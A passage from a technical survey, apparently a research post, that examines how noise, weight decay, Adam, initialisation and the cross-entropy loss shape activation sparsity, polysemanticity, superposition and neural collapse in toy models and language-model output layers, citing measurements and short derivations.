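Noise has a clearer effect on how many neurons are active. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 10,000 hidden ReLU neurons to reconstruct clean image data from noisy versions, using a squared-error loss with no penalty on activity. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons were active on any one input after training.

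The ReLU is central to their explanation. A neuron whose input is far below zero outputs nothing, so it blocks the noise. When the input is near zero, noise switches the neuron on and off, and also raises its average output because the ReLU removes only the negative side. Training therefore favours neurons that are off by default and rise well above the threshold when they are needed. Two neurons that are active together also pass on correlated noise if their input weights are similar, so training favours neurons that specialise in different patterns. Sigmoid and tanh networks, which have no comparable "off" region, did not become sparse.

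An approximation like the one used for the logits would miss this effect. For small noise, the penalty under squared error reduces to the squared size of the network's derivatives with respect to its inputs. Bricken and colleagues report that training with this penalty instead of noise does not produce sparse activations. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) derives the corresponding penalty for cross-entropy with noise in the hidden layers, which weights the derivatives by the same matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ. This is also a small-noise approximation, so it cannot fully describe noise that pushes neurons across the threshold.

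The effect also appeared in classifiers but was weaker. On CIFAR-10 images, the share of active neurons fell from 66% without noise to 45% with a noise level of 0.3, while accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a classifier only has to group the images into ten classes, so interference between its representations matters less.

They also trained small three-block GPT-2 language models to predict the next token, adding noise before the feedforward layer in every block and later removing it. At a noise level of 3, the share of active neurons in the three layers was 6%, 2% and 13%, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% without noise. The layers stayed sparse after the noise was removed, with no significant loss of performance. AlexNet, an older image network, did not recover as well. Its validation accuracy fell from 82% to about 62%, and its apparent sparsity came from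 neurons that never fired.

These experiments show that noise can cause activation sparsity, but they leave two gaps in the argument for the hypothesis. First, sparse activity doesn't show that features overlap, and a hidden layer with 10,000 neurons may have enough room to represent its features without overlap. Second, the noise had a fixed size, whereas interference would grow with the network's weights. When Bricken and colleagues added noise deeper inside a three-layer network, the earlier layers developed very large weights and biases, which made the noise small by comparison.

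Linda's experiment with small circuits came closer to producing interference. She added noise to the inputs to imitate the middle of a network, where features arrive noisy because earlier layers have stored them in superposition. The noise made each circuit use far fewer neurons, but the circuits did not stay distinguishable, so noise and squared error together did not produce a useful overlapping arrangement. Linda and Phil do not report repeating the experiment with cross-entropy, which would show whether noise and that loss together do better.

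Later work has also questioned whether added noise is needed. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* that sparse activations appear in many transformers after ordinary training. In the language model T5, so few neurons are active that skipping the rest could save about 90% of the computation in the second half of each feedforward layer. Their analysis assumes cross-entropy and links activation sparsity to flat minima, which are weight settings around which the loss changes slowly. Training tends to reach them because each update uses only a small sample of the data, which makes the gradient noisy.

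Peng and colleagues then made three changes to the networks, one of which strengthened this gradient noise. Together, the changes increased activation sparsity by at least 36% in relative terms on both images and text. Random sampling during training can therefore supply the noise even if the inputs contain no weak, unimportant features.

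## What do weight decay, initialisation and the optimiser contribute?

Weight decay, the starting weights and the optimiser can each change how features overlap, even with the same loss function. In toy models trained on squared error, weight decay alone determined whether the network represented nearly all the features or only about as many as it had dimensions. These settings also matter for cross-entropy, because its loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the outcome depends on what limits their growth.

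### Weight decay with a fixed loss

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it back up. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore used weight decay to control superposition. They trained the ReLU toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. Each input had one active feature on average. The frequency of feature i was proportional to 1/i^α, with α ranging from 0 (all features are equally common) to 2 (the most common feature occurs a million times as often as the rarest).

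The decay setting ranged from −1 to 1. Positive values are ordinary weight decay, and negative values pull each feature's vector toward a length of 1. Ten decay settings, 17 values of α and six widths gave 1,020 networks, all trained with the same squared-error loss.

After training, most directions had a length close to 0 or 1, so Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2. With small or negative weight decay, the networks represented nearly all 1,000 features. With large decay, they represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the common ones. This pattern held for every width and frequency distribution. At a decay of about 0.5, the networks came closest to giving each of the most common features its own dimension. Stronger decay could remove features that would have fitted without overlap.

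A simple calculation shows how a penalty on the weights can remove features. Take a feature of importance I that overlaps with no other, and let r be the squared length of its direction. In the linear toy model, with a penalty of λ times the squared length, the feature contributes

I(1 − r)² + λr

to the total. The best squared length is 1 − λ/(2I), or zero if I is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of importance 1 keeps a squared length of 0.9, one of importance 0.2 keeps 0.5, and one of importance 0.1 disappears. Interference reduces the benefit of representing a feature, so overlapping features disappear sooner. The networks in the sweep used a different form of decay, which makes the exact threshold harder to calculate, but they also lost rare features first.

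Negative weight decay lengthens a short direction whether or not the feature is worth representing, so the training rule partly explains why these networks represented so many features. The ten evenly spaced settings also skip zero, so the sweep has no network trained without decay. However, the overlap was useful. In larger models with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues found much lower loss with a decay of −1 than with 0.1. A decay of 0.1 was already enough to keep the number of represented features close to the number of dimensions. Ordinary weight decay had therefore kept training from reaching an overlapping solution with a lower loss.

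In the networks with strong superposition, about m²/2 features, where m is the number of dimensions, had vectors longer than 1. These were mostly the common features. When features were about equally common, the overlaps among these longer vectors were more uniform in size than those among random vectors. Rare features had shorter vectors and could overlap more heavily with one another than common features could.

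The sweep shows that the loss alone does not determine whether a network uses superposition. It does not rule out a role for cross-entropy, which Liu and colleagues say "may be important" in language models. They also note that some architectures fix the length of hidden states and weight rows at 1, which may promote superposition much as negative decay did in their models.

Weight decay does not always reduce overlap. Shi and colleagues describe models in which either a narrow layer or weight decay led correlated features to form clusters and circular arrangements. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that stronger decay increases superposition, but there the term means that tasks share directions in weight space. Solutions needed about 4.3 such directions at a decay of 0.5 or more, and about 6.3 at 0.3. That result is compatible with the sweep, which counted feature directions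 in activation space.

### The argument that cross-entropy mixes features

A different argument is that cross-entropy spreads features across neurons even when each feature could have its own neuron. If something limits the size of each weight, a network can still lower the loss by using more weights to enlarge its logits. Training should therefore favour dense matrices whose positive and negative entries are all about the same size.

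The argument came from a small network trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network represented numbers using two frequencies and mixed both into all four columns of its embedding, though it had room to separate them. The weights in the next layer were all close to 1 or −1. Multiplying the embedding by a suitable matrix separated the frequencies and made the next layer's weights sparse.

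Hadamard matrices are the natural candidates for such mixing. Their entries are all 1 or −1, and their rows are perpendicular. The smallest useful one is

H = [1, 1; 1, −1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Consider a network with two features, two linear neurons and two classes, in which each feature indicates one class. The simplest solution gives each feature a neuron with a weight of 1 going in and a weight of 1 coming out. Feature 1 then produces the logits (1, 0), a margin of 1.

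If both sets of weights are H instead, feature 1 activates the neurons as (1, 1). The logit for class 1 is 1 + 1 = 2, and the logit for class 2 is 1 − 1 = 0. The margin has doubled, although no weight is larger than before. For an N × N Hadamard matrix, the same replacement multiplies the margin by N.

Each feature now activates two neurons instead of one. The two features still have perpendicular directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), so this is polysemanticity without superposition.

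### Which limits reward mixing

The comparison above limits the size of each individual weight. A plain L2 penalty instead adds up the squares of all the weights. The Hadamard solution has eight weights of size 1 and the original has four, so the Hadamard solution's penalty is twice as large. Dividing H by √2 makes the penalties equal, but it also brings the margin back to 1.

Let A be the weights into a linear layer, B the weights out of it, and Q any orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Replacing A with QA and B with BQᵀ leaves the logits unchanged, because BQᵀQA = BA. It also leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so an L2 penalty doesn't favour mixed features over separate ones, or the reverse.

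The table compares four arrangements, using the same vectors for the features and the classes.

| Directions of features 1 and 2 | Largest weight | Sum of squared weights | Margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.313 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71 | 4 | 1 | 0.313 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.127 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.018 |

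The last row shows a weakness in the argument. When every weight has a maximum size of 1, the perpendicular Hadamard arrangement is better than separate neurons, but opposite directions are better still. In the Hadamard arrangement, the first neuron has the same weights for both features. It adds 1 to both logits, which has no effect on cross-entropy, so the whole margin comes from the second neuron. If the features have opposite signs on both neurons, both neurons contribute to the margin. A limit on each weight therefore favours dense weights, but combined with cross-entropy it favours the opposite directions that neural collapse predicts for two classes.

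The argument also requires a layer without a ReLU. A ReLU would change the activations for feature 2 from (1, −1) to (1, 0), making both logits 1, so they would no longer identify the correct class. Layer normalisation has also been proposed as a cause of mixing, but it does not obviously provide the missing limit either. Apart from subtracting the mean, it controls the length of the activation vector, which a rotation does not change.

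Mixed features can also appear without any pressure to mix. If every rotation of a linear layer is equally good, random starting weights are unlikely to lead to the one rotation that lines features up with neurons. Chance rotation could explain why the modular-addition network mixed its frequencies, but it would not usually produce weights that all have the same size. A limit on the size of individual weights fits that pattern better.

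### Where a limit on each weight could come from

Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train language models, can supply such a limit. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the weight moves by about the learning rate at every step, however small the gradient is. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights. At each step, the decay shrinks a weight by the learning rate times λ times the weight, where λ is the decay strength. The two effects balance when the weight reaches a size of 1/λ.

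Xie and Li (2024) proved a version of this intuition in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*. If AdamW converges, its final weights satisfy the KKT conditions (the standard first-order conditions) for minimising the loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in absolute value. If the loss is convex, the final weights minimise it under that limit. The theorem assumes that each step uses the whole training set, that the loss is continuously differentiable, and that the learning rates never increase but have an infinite sum. It also assumes that Adam's average of past gradients doesn't have a longer memory than its average of squared gradients. Xie and Li give a counterexample that shows why this last condition matters.

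The conditions imply that any weight with a nonzero gradient must be exactly 1/λ or −1/λ. With squared error, if a linear network can fit the targets exactly with weights between these limits, its gradients can all be zero, and the theorem does not force any weight to a limit. With cross-entropy, if the same network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so some gradients must be nonzero and some weights must be at a limit.

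In the example with two features, giving each feature its own neuron fails this test. The weight from neuron 2 to class 1 is zero but has a nonzero gradient. Neuron 2 responds only to feature 2, so making that weight negative would lower the wrong logit whenever feature 2 is present, and AdamW cannot converge to this arrangement. The Hadamard arrangement passes, but only because the gradients on its first neuron cancel exactly. A small difference between the two features on that neuron would grow until the two had opposite signs on it.

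At a weight decay of 0.1, the limit on each weight is 10. If a network's weights stay far below 10, training may end long before the limit affects their arrangement.

Adam can have a similar effect even without weight decay. When a linear classifier separates its training data, the weights keep growing under cross-entropy, so researchers study which direction they settle on. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that Adam favours the direction with the largest margin relative to the largest weight, whereas gradient descent favours the one with the largest margin relative to the length of the weight vector.

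Suppose a linear classifier has a strong input and a weak one, and the correct class always adds 10 to the strong input and 1 to the weak one. Gradient descent would favour weights in the ratio 10 to 1. Adam would favour equal weights, which gives the weak input more influence than it would have under gradient descent. The example doesn't show how the optimiser affects the arrangement of feature directions, because a linear classifier has none to arrange.

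The same work compared the optimisers on a dataset of 50 examples with 50 inputs each, chosen from ten random datasets because the two solutions differed most on it. Gradient descent approached the largest margin for a given overall length, but Adam did not, with or without its stability constant, a small number that prevents division by zero.

Later results make Adam's preference less certain:

- **Stability constant.** Once gradients become much smaller than this constant, Adam behaves more like ordinary gradient descent. An earlier theorem therefore predicts that it eventually reaches gradient descent's solution, although the experiment did not show this with a constant of 10⁻⁸. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) analyses both kinds of margin with a fixed constant.
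- **Batch size.** *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam provably reaches gradient descent's solution if it uses one example at a time. Signum, a simpler optimiser that uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, keeps the preference for a limit on each weight at any batch size.
- **More classes.** *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) extends the analysis to many classes by bounding Adam's margin from below and its largest weight from above.

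Large language models train on small batches of the data, so neither the theorems about training on the full dataset nor the results about training on single examples apply to them directly. There is a plausible source for the limit that the mixing argument needs, but no experiment covered here changed the optimiser while keeping cross-entropy fixed and then measured the angles between features.

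### Features that share a neuron by chance

Starting weights can make features share neurons without any of these pressures. *Incidental polysemanticity* studies this in a version of the toy model with tied weights, a ReLU on the output and no biases. The network has at least as many neurons as features, and each input contains exactly one feature. The training loss is squared error plus an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

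At first, every feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Training changes them in two main ways. Squared error lengthens the feature's direction by increasing each weight in proportion to its current size. The L1 penalty reduces every nonzero weight at the same constant rate, λ. A weight therefore grows only if its size is above

λ / (1 − |W_i|²)

where |W_i|² is the squared length of the feature's direction. With λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1 when the squared length is 0.9, and 0.5 when it is 0.98. As the direction approaches its full length, the threshold eliminates more and more of the smaller weights, until the feature has only one neuron left. This is usually the neuron that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

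Two features can start with their largest weights on the same neuron. What happens next depends on the signs:

- If both weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false positive reading for the other. Both weights come under pressure to shrink, and at least one feature usually loses the neuron.
- If the weights have opposite signs, the false readings are negative and the ReLU removes them. Neither feature has any reason to move, so they continue to share the neuron.

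With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a probability of 1/m of starting on the same neuron and a probability of 1/2 of having opposite signs there. The expected number of shared (polysemantic) neurons is therefore about n²/(4m).

For 256 features, the estimate is 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and four in a layer of 4,096. The researchers trained networks across this range and found that both the trend and the factor of 1/4 were fairly accurate. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,000 neurons, about 64 times the number of features. Making a layer slightly wider than the number of features therefore does not guarantee that each feature gets its own neuron.

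The features that share a neuron point in opposite directions, so they overlap even though the network has room to make them perpendicular. This overlap is not superposition and does not require cross-entropy. Under squared error with a ReLU, opposite and perpendicular directions are equally good for these inputs, while a softmax classifier would slightly favour opposite ones.

One reader objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together, because features with opposite signs cancel when both are active. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features occurred independently and often enough. One of the researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that testing this would be useful.

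Another limitation is the L1 penalty, which ordinary training seldom includes. Without some pressure toward sparse activations, the layer in this model could rotate freely, and its individual neurons would have no special meaning. Shi and colleagues report that a later version of this work, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, found that noise can also preserve chance sharing and observed the effect in trained models. The later version presents chance as a second origin of polysemanticity that can operate alongside a shortage of neurons.

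Training the same network from several random starts could help distinguish sharing that arises by chance from sharing caused by the data. Chance should pair different features in each run. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, cat and dog ended up next to each other in all five runs. *Incidental polysemanticity* also suggests undoing the sharing by duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and continuing training. If the neuron was shared only by chance, the two copies might then specialise in different features.

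### Does training reach the arrangement with the lowest loss?

Starting weights also matter for neural collapse, in which the class vectors form a simplex. Proofs that a simplex is the best arrangement do not show that training reaches it. Earlier work had shown only that training without weight decay approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum-margin problem. That point could have been a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although better arrangements exist.

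Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved in *Diagonalizing the Softmax* that a two-layer linear network trained with cross-entropy converges to neural collapse. In their network, each training example has its own input vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the first layer can give each example any hidden state. This makes the network equivalent to the model with free hidden states used in most neural-collapse theory.

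Their proof uses a Hadamard matrix for a different purpose than the mixing argument does. Each of its columns except the first divides the classes into two equal groups, one positive and one negative. For four classes, the three divisions are

- (+, −, +, −)
- (+, +, −, −)
- (+, −, −, +)

Garrod and colleagues choose starting weights so that the logits are a combination of these patterns. They prove that the softmax preserves the patterns. Training then changes only their strengths. The class vectors form a simplex when all the strengths are equal.

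The margin between two classes is proportional to the total strength of the patterns that give them opposite signs. If the three strengths are 3, 2 and 1, the margins in the proof's units are 8, 6 and 10. The loss depends mostly on the smallest margin, which the two weaker patterns both contribute to. The weakest pattern therefore grows about seven times as fast as the strongest in proportion to its strength, which makes the strengths more equal.

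To prove that this always works, Garrod and colleagues track how far each pattern's share of the total strength is from an equal share, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Its rate of change is a positive factor times a sum over pairs of margins:

Σ_{i,j} (x_i − x_j)(e^{−x_i} − e^{−x_j})

The larger of two margins has the smaller exponential, so no term is positive. The divergence keeps falling until the margins, and therefore the strengths, are equal.

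The theorem has several assumptions:

- The number of classes is a power of two, and all classes have the same number of examples.
- The starting weights have the special Hadamard structure, with matching strengths in the two layers.
- Every pattern starts with a positive strength.
- Training follows gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and has no weight decay.

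The assumption about positive strengths matters because a pattern whose strength starts at zero stays at zero. With four classes and strengths of 1, 1 and 0, the class vectors form a square in a plane. Every class still has a positive margin, so the loss can approach zero without the network using a third dimension.

A very weak third pattern can have almost the same effect. If the strengths start at 1, 1 and 0.001, solving the equations shows that the third is still only about 1% of the other two when the loss has fallen to a few billionths. Training would eventually produce a simplex, but progress slows exponentially as the logits grow. In practice, training would stop with the four classes in nearly two dimensions, even though the network had room for a simplex.

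Ordinary random initialisation makes this unlikely. Garrod and colleagues proved that if the starting weights are very small and the hidden layer is very wide, the early stage of training brings the logits close to those of a simplex. In ten runs with four classes and four hidden dimensions, networks with small random weights and networks with the Hadamard structure both approached a simplex. With 16 classes, the two kinds behaved less alike.

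When the same model is trained with squared error from suitable starting weights, each pattern's strength grows independently along an S-shaped curve toward a fixed target, without the exponential slowdown. Cross-entropy behaves the same way while the logits are small, but as they grow, the softmax makes each pattern's growth depend on all the others. By a common measure of distance from neural collapse, the strengths can become less equal for a long time before they start to even out when there are eight or more classes.

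*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks with small starting weights. The proof requires inner products to be positive between inputs from the same class and zero or negative between inputs from different classes. This is a strong restriction, since photos of cats and dogs have a lot in common.

The theorem of Garrod and colleagues applies only if the layer has at least one dimension for each pattern, which means at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes. In a narrower layer, some strengths must be zero from the start. For four classes in a plane, the equations still lead to a square, which is the softmax code for that case. For eight or more classes, some arrangements with missing patterns are stable even though the remaining strengths are unequal. It is therefore still unknown whether training reaches a softmax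 code when classes greatly outnumber dimensions.

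## Do the output layers of language models show the predicted overlap?

The class vectors of large language models overlap, and in the four model families with the most detailed measurements, no token's vector has shrunk to zero. Both findings fit the theory that cross-entropy favours giving every class its own direction. They do not show that cross-entropy is responsible, because random vectors would also overlap and all these models were trained with the same loss.

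Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so some of its token vectors must overlap unless about 124,000 of them are zero. But *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) counts overlap as superposition only if a decoder can also approximately recover each feature. Comparing the number of tokens with the number of dimensions can't establish this, so it remains open whether a model keeps its rare tokens recoverable, or instead gives them zero vectors or makes many of them share one.

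### Measurements in four model families

The main measurements come from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. Liu and colleagues downloaded the output matrices of four model families: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and four sizes of GPT-2. They scaled every class vector to length 1 and calculated the absolute inner product of every pair.

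The mean squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions in the model's hidden state. For m = 4,096, a typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016. The points were noisy, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them. The average covers all pairs of tokens, so we cannot tell from it whether rare tokens overlap more than common ones.

They then looked at the vectors' original lengths. No vector in any model had zero length, and the average length hardly depended on the model's size. They concluded that these models represent all their tokens and are therefore in strong superposition.

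A class vector's nonzero length is weaker evidence that the model has learned a feature in a softmax output layer than in the toy model. The gradient on the class vector of token k is (p_k − y_k)h, where h is the hidden state, p_k is the predicted probability of the token, and y_k is 1 if the token comes next and 0 otherwise. If a token never occurs in the training data, y_k is always 0, so every step pushes its vector away from the current hidden state. The vector can therefore become quite long even though the model has learned nothing about when to predict the token.

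Adding the same vector to every class vector also leaves the softmax output unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every logit. For example, the class vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions. Adding (0, 3) to both gives (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which have a cosine of 0.8, but the model's predictions stay the same. The lengths of class vectors and the angles between them therefore partly reflect a shift that has no effect on the output.

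The average overlap is better evidence against large-scale merging. If 10% of the tokens in a model of width 4,096 shared a single direction, those pairs alone would raise the mean squared overlap by about 0.01, which is 41 times 1/m and large enough to detect even with noisy measurements. But if every token shared its direction with one other token, the average would rise by only about 3%. Grivas and colleagues tested more directly whether tokens remain usable by searching for tokens that can never have the largest logit, and they found such tokens only in translation models.

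### The smallest possible overlap

The Welch bound limits how small the overlaps can be. For n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the largest overlap is at least

max |w_i · w_j| ≥ √[(n − m) / (m(n − 1))]

The proof works by bounding the average:

1. The n × n matrix of inner products has a 1 in every diagonal position, so its eigenvalues add up to n.
2. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those m are all equal to n/m, which gives n²/m.
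3. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting n for the diagonal leaves at least n²/m − n for the overlaps.
4. There are n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries, so the mean squared overlap is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the mean.

For 128,000 tokens in m = 4,096 dimensions, the mean squared overlap is at least 0.000236. Random directions give an expected value of exactly 1/m, or 0.000244, so training could lower the average by only about 3%. A value near 1/m is therefore not evidence that training found an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues make the same argument about overlapping codes in general, and prove that the bound holds for any linear decoder scaled so that each feature contributes 1 to its own readout.

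The largest overlap has more room to shrink. The Welch bound is 0.0154 in this example. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) fitted a formula to the best of 1,000 random draws. The formula gives a largest overlap of about 0.093, six times the bound.

Trained vectors can have much closer neighbours than random ones. *LLaCO* (2026) examines the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter a model, of eight models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In every model, at least 94.8% of pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. But the average cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across the models. Guha attributes many of these close pairs to variants of a word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

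Input embeddings are an unreliable guide to output layers in models that use separate matrices for the two. Guha found that a token's input and output vectors in such models were largely perpendicular. Some models use one matrix for both, which is called tying, so measurements of their input embeddings also describe their output layers.

Most tied models in Guha's sample had much larger overlaps. Guha measures overlap as the mean cosine plus two standard deviations, μ + 2σ, which was 0.36, 0.26 and 0.21 for the tied Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Random vectors would give 0.07 or less. Since (μ + 2σ)² is at most 5(μ² + σ²), the mean squared overlap in these models is at least 18 to 23 times 1/m. It may still shrink in proportion to 1/m as the models get wider.

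Guha takes high cosines as a sign that a model does not use superposition in its embeddings. High cosines don't show this for the output layer, because adding the same vector to every class vector would raise the cosines without making any token harder to predict. Subtracting the average class vector before measuring the angles would remove this ambiguity.

### How overlap enters the cross-entropy loss

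The toy models behind the 1/m prediction use squared error, so Liu and colleagues needed an argument that cross-entropy behaves similarly. They consider a context with only one possible next token, i, and assume that the hidden state has length 1 and points along that token's class vector, W_i. If r is the length of W_i, the correct logit is r. A wrong token j has the logit o_j = W_i · W_j / r. The derivation then takes five steps:

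1. The loss is L = log[1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(o_j − r)].
2. If every o_j is small, exp(o_j) is approximately 1 + o_j + o_j²/2. The sum inside the logarithm becomes e^(−r) [(n − 1) + Σ o_j + ½ Σ o_j²].
3. If that whole sum is small, log(1 + x) is approximately x, so the sum is also the loss.
4. The term n − 1 does not depend on the overlaps. The term Σ o_j would vanish if positive and negative overlaps cancelled. Liu and colleagues expect a small positive remainder, because "I like" can continue with "cats" or "dogs", which pulls such tokens together. They treat this remainder as a property of the text that does not depend on width.
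5. The part that depends on width is then ½ e^(−r) Σ o_j². If the class vectors have similar lengths and a mean squared cosine of 1/m, this is about n r² e^(−r) / (2m), which halves when the width doubles.

With 128,000 tokens, 4,096 dimensions and r = 16, the loss from the first term is about 0.0144, and the part that depends on width is about 0.00045.

The small-overlap assumption in step 2 holds for typical pairs but not for close neighbours. Step 3 requires r to be well above log n, which is 11.8 here, so the logits are large. At r = 16, a typical cosine of 1/64 gives a wrong logit of 0.25, which is small enough for the approximation in step 2. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.4 gives a logit of 6.4, whose exponential is about 600, but the approximation gives only 28. Seven such neighbours would add as much to the loss as the width-dependent term.

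The remainder in step 4 can also matter. In this example, an average cosine of 0.002 makes Σ o_j as large as ½ Σ o_j². If the average cosine changed with width, the loss might no longer follow 1/m.

The argument also holds only if r stays about the same at every width. In the simplified setting, longer class vectors would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Liu and colleagues argue informally that uncertainty in real text prevents this, because many contexts have several plausible continuations, and if the vectors were too long, almost every hidden state would give nearly all the probability to one token. Their finding that average vector length hardly changes with model size supports this argument only partly, because the logits also depend on the length of the hidden state. Standard layer normalisation gives the hidden state a length of about √m before a learned rescaling, and the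 rescaling would have to cancel this growth with width.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the expansion describes how overlap raises the loss. Squared overlaps raise the cross-entropy much as they raise the squared error, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice of loss does not affect the scaling. But if both losses lead to the same scaling, we cannot tell from observing it in language models which loss caused the overlap.

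### Does the loss fall as models get wider?

To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues measured each model's loss on four text datasets and fitted

L = C / m^α + a constant

The fit used the same C and α for all the models and a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset, for a total of 18 fitted parameters. The exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1. The exponent estimated from published results for Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on model size and data, was 0.88 ± 0.06.

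Wider models usually have more layers too, so this fit cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth. In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), Liu and Gore fitted separate terms for both, along with one for training time:

L = c_τ / τ^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ + L_0

Here τ is training time adjusted for the learning rate, ℓ is the number of layers, and L_0 is the loss that remains because text is unpredictable. The formula fitted Pythia well, but Liu and Gore consider the evidence on width and depth less conclusive than the evidence on time, because the models cover a limited range of sizes. Chinchilla provided stronger support. They could not separate the effects of width and depth in a third family, Farseer, because its width is exactly proportional to its depth. According to their formula, a model with the best shape for its size has twice as much loss from limited width as from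 limited depth.

Liu and Gore attribute the dependence on width to superposition. They attribute the fall in loss with the cube root of training time to softmax. They also discuss a rival theory that larger models have a lower loss because they learn more of the rare patterns in the data. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but do not identify why the whole network's loss falls. They call for tests of whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

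### When does a model drop features?

*Emergent phases of superposition* examines this question in the ReLU toy model, using squared error. In one experiment, the model had 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 active in each input. Narrow models gave some features vectors of substantial length and the rest vectors close to zero, even though all the features were equally important. Above a critical width, all the feature vectors had similar lengths.

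The split reflects a trade-off. Dropping a feature adds a fixed amount to the loss, while representing it adds interference that shrinks as the model gets wider. With E active features out of n, the two costs are comparable at a width of roughly

E log(n/E)

up to a constant factor. The loss falls in proportion to 1/m only above this width. Below it, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and widening the model helps much less. When some features are more common than others, the rarest are the last to get vectors.

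For 128,000 features with 50 active at once, the formula gives a threshold width of about 390, far below Llama 3 8B's 4,096. Token frequencies are much more uneven than those in these experiments, which would raise the threshold by an unknown amount. Still, the estimate suggests that if its outputs passed through a ReLU, a model of this width could keep every token even under squared error. Keeping every token is therefore not a distinctive sign of cross-entropy. The researchers have not checked whether the same transition occurs with other losses.

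### The same loss can produce different output layers

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of training data, but kept the same next-token objective. They measured the effective rank of each model's output matrix, which is high when the class vectors spread evenly over the available dimensions and low when they concentrate in a few.

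Smaller batches and weaker weight decay both lowered the effective rank. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum, so neither the training objective nor the loss a model reaches determines how its class vectors are arranged. Batch size had a much smaller effect in the larger models, so it may matter less at the scale of Llama 3 8B.

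Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common tokens dominate the gradients in small batches and push many class vectors in similar directions. They also cite work that attributes much of this alignment to AdamW. A possible explanation is that Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately. The entries of the softmax gradient, p − y, sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the class vectors, but Adam's rescaling can make that sum drift and give all the vectors a shared component.

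Weight decay would tend to remove such a component, since the component adds to the penalty without improving the predictions. This fits the finding that models with weak decay had more closely aligned class vectors. Effective rank measures how many dimensions the vectors use, not how many tokens have usable vectors, so the result need not conflict with the toy-model sweep, where strong decay eliminated features.

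### The missing comparison

None of these follow-ups trained a language model on a different loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the loss in small networks and found that it determined whether features shared neurons, but those networks computed simple functions and had no softmax. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study why language models have so much superposition. They name cross-entropy and softmax as possible reasons, along with the sparsity of language, since a sentence uses only a small fraction of the vocabulary.

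A direct test would be to train the same small language model with cross-entropy and with squared error on the raw logits, using the same data, width and optimiser. The two losses should produce different results because the logits do not pass through a ReLU. When each context has only one possible next token, squared error favours keeping the most common tokens and dropping the rest, while cross-entropy favours giving every token a usable direction. Training a third model with squared error on the softmax probabilities would help separate the effect of the softmax from that of the logarithm.

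## Does the pressure from the loss reach features in hidden layers?

Cross-entropy influences the features in hidden layers because training adjusts every layer to lower the loss, but its gradient doesn't require those features to overlap. The loss acts on them only through their effect on the logits, as squared error does. In the closest experiment on a language model's hidden layer, neurons came to share many features under squared error alone.

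### The gradient on the last hidden state

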